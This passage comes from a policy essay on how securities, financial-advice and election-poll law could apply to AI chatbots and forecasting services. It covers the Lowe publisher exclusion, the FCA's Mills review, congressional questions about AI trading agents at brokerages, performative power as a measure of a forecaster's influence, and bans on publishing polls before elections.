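The advice must also concern securities. Advice about whether to sell Nvidia shares does, but a forecast of whether the central bank will cut rates generally does not. Advice about whether a savings account is safe probably doesn't either, because an ordinary bank deposit isn't a security. A service could therefore start a bank run without giving advice that the Act covers.

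If the advice does concern securities, the provider needs the publisher's exclusion. The table compares Lowe's newsletter with two AI services, one that publishes the same hourly forecasts to everyone and one that answers questions privately.

| Requirement | Lowe's newsletter | Hourly public forecasts | Chatbot asked about a user's own savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | No sign that he was promoting his own holdings | Yes, if the provider has no stake in the subject | Doubtful if the answer concerns the chatbot's maker or an advertiser |
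| General circulation | Same text for every subscriber | Same figures for everyone | Anyone can ask, but each answer has one reader |
| Regular circulation | Irregular, but not timed to market events | Fixed schedule | Whenever the user asks, often just after news |
| Impersonal | Yes | Yes | No, if the answer uses her salary, debts or holdings |

The hourly service looks like publishing, while the private answer about someone's savings looks like advice. The SEC's own rules weaken any defence that *Lowe* was about relationships between people and that nobody forms a relationship of trust with software. The rule that lets internet-only advisers register with the SEC, as amended in 2024, describes advice that software generates from personal information each client supplies through a website. Automated investment services already register as advisers, but no court has yet decided whether the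 provider of a general chatbot must do the same.

A single conversation can move from general information to personal advice. A user who asks what analysts expect from Nvidia gets something like a newspaper article. If she then pastes in her portfolio and asks what to sell, she gets something like a consultation, and the provider can't register for only that part of the conversation. The provider could refuse the second question or have the chatbot ignore what it knows about her, which would make the answer worse. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may also tailor its answer to the first question.

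The forecaster who shorted a bank before publishing could also lose the exclusion if her forecast amounts to advice about the bank's shares, because her commentary is hardly disinterested. She would then owe her clients the disclosure that the Supreme Court required in the 1963 newsletter case.

### Index providers and the European duty

The test in *Lowe* depends on whether advice is personal, regardless of how many people act on it. The SEC came close to reopening that question in June 2022, when it asked for comments on whether some information providers were advisers. It named companies that compile share indexes or design model portfolios (recommended mixes of investments), and services that estimate the prices of hard-to-value securities.

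Index providers are a hard case. In November 2020 S&P Dow Jones Indices announced that Tesla would join the S&P 500, and Tesla's shares rose about 8% the next day. The announcement was public and impersonal, but every fund that tracked the index had to buy the shares. The SEC asked whether providers who use their own judgement in this way were still just publishers. The SEC's *Comments on Request for Comment on Certain Information Providers* lists replies including those from the fund manager Dimensional, the accountants PwC and the US Chamber of Commerce. By the end of 2025 the SEC had not proposed a rule in response. The same question would arise if loan contracts began to refer to an AI system's default probabilities.

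The EU's Market Abuse Regulation imposes duties to be objective and disclose interests that can apply to people without a licence, but it is stricter with professionals. If an analyst, a bank or anyone else whose main business is producing recommendations publishes an opinion on a share's future price, that opinion counts as a recommendation. Other people come under the rule only when they directly propose a particular investment decision. Professionals must also explain how they valued the share and say whether they hold a position larger than 0.5% of the company's share capital.

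A specialist AI company that publishes share forecasts would probably have the professional's duties, while a general chatbot's maker would probably have the lighter ones, and only for answers such as "buy this share". But the rule covers only recommendations meant for the public or for channels that reach it. A private recommendation based on the user's circumstances falls under a different EU law, which generally requires a licence. If a user asks "Should I buy Nvidia?" without giving any details about herself and the chatbot says yes, the answer is neither public nor clearly personal, so perhaps neither law covers it.

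### Britain's review of general chatbots

British law draws a similar line, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has considered chatbots more directly than the SEC has. A company needs the FCA's permission to give personal recommendations about investments, but not to give general information. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, reviewed for the FCA's board how AI might change this. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) finds that the line works well for human conversations but less well when software can tailor every answer.

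Regulated firms told Mills that they can't offer the personal help that chatbots give freely. A recent reform lets them make recommendations to groups of customers with similar characteristics, but a chatbot with a user's bank statement can be more specific. Mills also warns that chatbots may start to earn money from referrals and paid placement. They would then resemble financial salespeople while remaining outside the rules.

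He still sees chatbots as an opportunity, because only about 9% of consumers use traditional regulated advice. Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk partly disagrees. He argues in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that a plausible-sounding chatbot won't fill this gap unless its makers build it around a real understanding of the client.

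For the review, a polling company surveyed about 5,000 British consumers in April 2026. The FCA set quotas to make the sample representative of people with bank accounts. About 26% trusted general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. When asked about a person who had received investment advice from a general AI tool, only 40% knew that the person had no formal route to redress.

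A smaller survey in July covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% thought they could get compensation for bad AI advice. But 73% knew that AI could give them wrong information.

Mills recommended that the FCA review general chatbots within three to six months of his 6 July report. The review would examine how people use them for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and how the legal tests apply to a conversation. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to change the law, or do nothing. He also suggested that the FCA seek more direct use of a power, now held by the Treasury, to regulate a particular activity without requiring every company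 that does it to obtain full authorisation.

The FCA has so far preferred to work within existing law. On 19 October its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the agency was building six of his seven recommendations into its current work. She said AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", as Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, and asked providers for clear and consistent disclaimers. The FCA set no deadline for them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Three days later another official said the FCA would not advocate for legislative change, as Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports.

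Disclaimers could correct the mistake about compensation, which these surveys found most clearly. They would do less to change beliefs about accuracy, since most young investors already know that chatbots make errors.

The FCA considers general chatbots to be outside its remit, but says tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes this in Professional Adviser's *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). He has a point, because British law regulates activities rather than types of company. Mills remarks that the law would apply even to a dentist who gave regulated advice. If a chatbot recommends a particular pension fund to a particular person, it is hard to see why the tool's general purpose should matter. The FCA's best reply is that the law covers only advice given by way of business,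 and that a chatbot's maker is not in the advice business. Mills asked the review to examine that test.

In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of companies whose AI can act for customers. These companies must work out whether their products give regulated advice or arrange deals, and Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that they may have to check again as they add functions. The FCA also plans a "policy sprint" with technology companies. Neither the document nor the sprint is the study of general chatbots that Mills proposed, and his six months end in early January 2027.

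### AI agents at American brokerages

In the United States, the pressure has come from members of Congress. Some retail brokerages now let customers connect another company's AI agent to their accounts and have it trade for them. The brokerages disclose that they do not control, supervise or audit these agents. On 23 June 2026, seven members of the House of Representatives, led by Bill Foster, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about the arrangement. They asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026).

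The seventh question is when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. Other questions are whether a brokerage keeps its duties to a customer who brings her own agent, whether similar agents might all trade the same way, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress. The letter also urges the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal on algorithms.

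No reply appears to have become public. The signatories include the senior minority members of three House subcommittees, who can ask for answers but can't compel them. In general remarks that spring, Atkins had already rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime, but said its speed and scale were new, according to *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. He also listed possible rules on when trading software makes its provider a broker.

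*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* praises the SEC's response to electronic trading systems in the 1990s. The systems did some of what stock exchanges did, and the SEC let them register as brokers instead of meeting every requirement for an exchange. A similar category for AI providers might require them to keep records, test for conflicts of interest and provide a channel for complaints, without the full duties of an adviser.

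### Whether a forecast can need a licence

The main constitutional objection to licensing forecasters is that a licence is permission to speak, which a government could refuse to a critic or take away. The SEC tried to stop Lowe from publishing anything about securities because of his past offences, without showing that his newsletters were false. Three of the justices who sided with him would have decided the case on this constitutional ground. In 1999 a federal court agreed with their reasoning and held that the CFTC could not make a group of publishers of commodity newsletters and trading software register. The CFTC then exempted from registration advisers who give everyone the same advice and do not direct customers' accounts.

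Justice Byron White, who wrote for those three, also gave the best answer to the objection. In his view, the government may license someone who personally manages a client's affairs and exercises judgement for her. Without that personal connection, a licensing rule restricts speech as such. Under White's test, the government could license an AI agent that holds a user's account details and places her trades. It could also license a chatbot that collects her circumstances and tells her which funds to sell, though that case is less clear because the chatbot only gives advice.

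Recent cases have weakened the less clear half of this answer. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for a retired Texas vet who had advised pet owners by e-mail without examining their animals, protecting his advice even though it was personal.

Another reply, that software has no free-speech rights, is a poor foundation for licensing. American courts also protect people's right to receive information, so a user denied an answer could object even if the software has no rights of its own. The reply has some support from a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

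A regulator's rules are easier to defend in court if it requires permission only for acting on a customer's account, and relies on fraud law and factual disclosure for everything else. Courts readily accept rules that require advertisers to state plain facts, so a regulator could probably make a provider disclose that it owns shares in a company it discusses. Requiring the provider to publish conditional forecasts, such as a bank's chance of failing if depositors stay, would be harder to defend because it could force the provider to state an opinion it does not hold.

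### Measuring who is influential enough

A regulator that wants to exempt small forecasters needs to know how much each one changes what people do. Contract values and user counts don't measure this. In 2022, Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of it, which they called performative power.

The measure compares what each person does now, *z*(*u*), with what she would do if the provider took some other action *f*, written *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*). Performative power is the average size of that change across everyone concerned, for whichever available action changes behaviour most:

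*P* = max over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))]

Here dist is the distance between the two behaviours and E is the expected value.

Suppose that 60% of a bank's depositors consult one forecasting service, and that all depositors have equal balances. If the service raised its forecast of the bank's failure from 20% to 95%, three-quarters of its users would withdraw everything. The average depositor's withdrawals would rise by 45% of her balance, which is the service's performative power in this case. If the bank can repay only 40% of its deposits at once, this service alone could exhaust its cash. A rival that reached 10% of depositors would have a performative power of 7.5% and could not do so by itself. A regulator could impose duties on the first service and not the second.

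Another reason the measure suits reflexive forecasts is that a provider with little performative power can gain little more by steering people than by just predicting them, as its inventors proved. A service below the threshold would therefore have little incentive to favour the forecast that causes a run.

Measuring this influence requires an experiment. Mendler-Dünner, Hardt and a colleague later studied Google's search engine with a browser extension that randomly rearranged results for volunteers, and recorded tens of thousands of clicks. Someone could run a similar experiment on a chatbot's shopping advice, but it would be unethical to show depositors a false 95% forecast. For trading, the ChatGPT outages give a rough minimum, since retail volume fell by 5.6% when the service was down. The influence could be larger because other changes to the service might have moved investors further,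 and the total hides any increases that offset decreases.

The result also depends on which forecasts a regulator counts. If it includes absurd ones, every popular service looks dangerous, although users would soon stop believing a service that published them. I would count only forecasts that the provider could plausibly defend.

A more serious problem is that leading models make many of the same mistakes, so five chatbots, each used by a fifth of a bank's depositors, might all fall below the threshold and still start a run together. The score also can't separate useful warnings from harmful ones, since both change behaviour. It can help a regulator decide whom to examine, but a high score isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

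### Forecasts with no security attached

Most forecasts that affect other people have nothing to do with shares. An epidemic forecast can lead a government to close schools. A forecast that one country will attack another may lead the second to mobilise, and the first may take that as a threat. These forecasts are reflexive, but most securities rules don't cover them because no securities are involved.

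Selective disclosure rules apply to issuers whose information the public is entitled to, and an epidemic has no issuer. Trading rules apply to securities, though event contracts are now a partial substitute because Americans can legally bet on elections. Registration depends on there being a recognised profession, but anyone can forecast a war. Investors can calculate what a misleading report cost them, but a court could not put a monetary value on the loss to a voter who stayed at home because her candidate seemed certain to win. Withholding forecasts at random could help distinguish predicting outcomes from influencing them across many small events, but not for a single election.

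Two ideas do carry over to forecasts outside finance. An AI company that sells to a defence ministry can still separate its sales staff from the people who build its forecaster. The rules for mechanical reliance carry over too. In July 2020 the United Nations released about $5 million because a flood forecast for Bangladesh had passed an agreed threshold, so that people could prepare before the water peaked. A forecast used this way needs a named source, a fixed method and a backup, as a loan contract does.

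### Bans on election polls

Outside finance, the nearest precedent for restricting forecasts that can affect what they predict is the ban on publishing opinion polls before an election. Italy bans new polls for the last 15 days of a campaign and Spain for the last five. France once banned them for a week, until its highest civil court held in 2001 that this violated freedom of expression. The French ban now covers only election day and the day before.

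In 1993 Canada banned publishing opinion polls during roughly the last three days of an election campaign. Newspaper companies challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court of Canada struck it down by five votes to three in *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998). The government had argued that polls might unduly influence voters, and that nobody would have time to expose a faulty poll published at the last minute.

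The majority rejected the first argument. It presumed that voters could judge for themselves how much weight to give a poll, and saw no harm in their using an accurate one. It accepted that faulty late polls could mislead people, but objected that the law suppressed every poll to stop a few bad ones, when publishing each poll's methods would have been a milder remedy. The dissenters thought Parliament could reasonably choose a short ban.

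Parliament acted on this suggestion in 2000. For the first 24 hours after a poll comes out, Canadian media must say who paid for it, who carried it out and when, how many people it covered and its margin of error. Publishing new polls is still illegal on election day until voting ends.

The Canadian disclosure rule would suit AI election forecasts if it required the model version, the date of the model's latest information and its record in past elections instead of the sample size. But the current law covers surveys of voters, and an AI system can estimate the result from old polls, prices and news without surveying anyone. A longer ban would be easy to evade. Spanish voters already read late polls in a newspaper from neighbouring Andorra, and a chatbot hosted abroad would be even easier to consult.

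### Whether polls change votes

The case for any ban depends on how much polls affect voters. People may join the side that seems to be winning, which researchers call a bandwagon effect, or they may stay home because the result looks settled.

The strongest evidence comes from French overseas territories. Some of them used to vote after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the likely winner, until a reform moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. Rebecca Morton and colleagues compared the two systems in a 2015 study and found that knowing the exit poll results lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points, and that those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner.

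Ordinary polls seem to matter less. Before the 2010 elections for state governors, Alan Gerber and colleagues showed American voters different polls, some suggesting a close race and some a clear one. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race but not their turnout. A much larger trial in 2014 also found little effect. But Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that postal voting in Geneva rose right after a poll showed that a referendum was close.

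Probabilities may have more influence than vote shares. If a candidate expects 52% of the vote and the typical error is two points, her chance of winning is about 84%. In experiments by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, published in 2020, people who saw a chance of winning were more certain of the result than people who saw the expected vote share. In a game where voting cost money, players voted less when one side was shown as much more likely to win. AI forecasting systems normally give probabilities.

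This evidence supports a rule for the hours when the result is nearly known, not a ban lasting days or weeks. The period could lengthen if AI forecasts become accurate enough to be nearly certain earlier in a campaign. American courts would probably reject even a one-day ban, but the main US television networks promised Congress in 1985 not to use exit polls to call a state until its polls had closed. A similar promise from the few companies that run most of the popular chatbots would cover much of the audience, though it would not bind anyone who runs an open model on their own computer.
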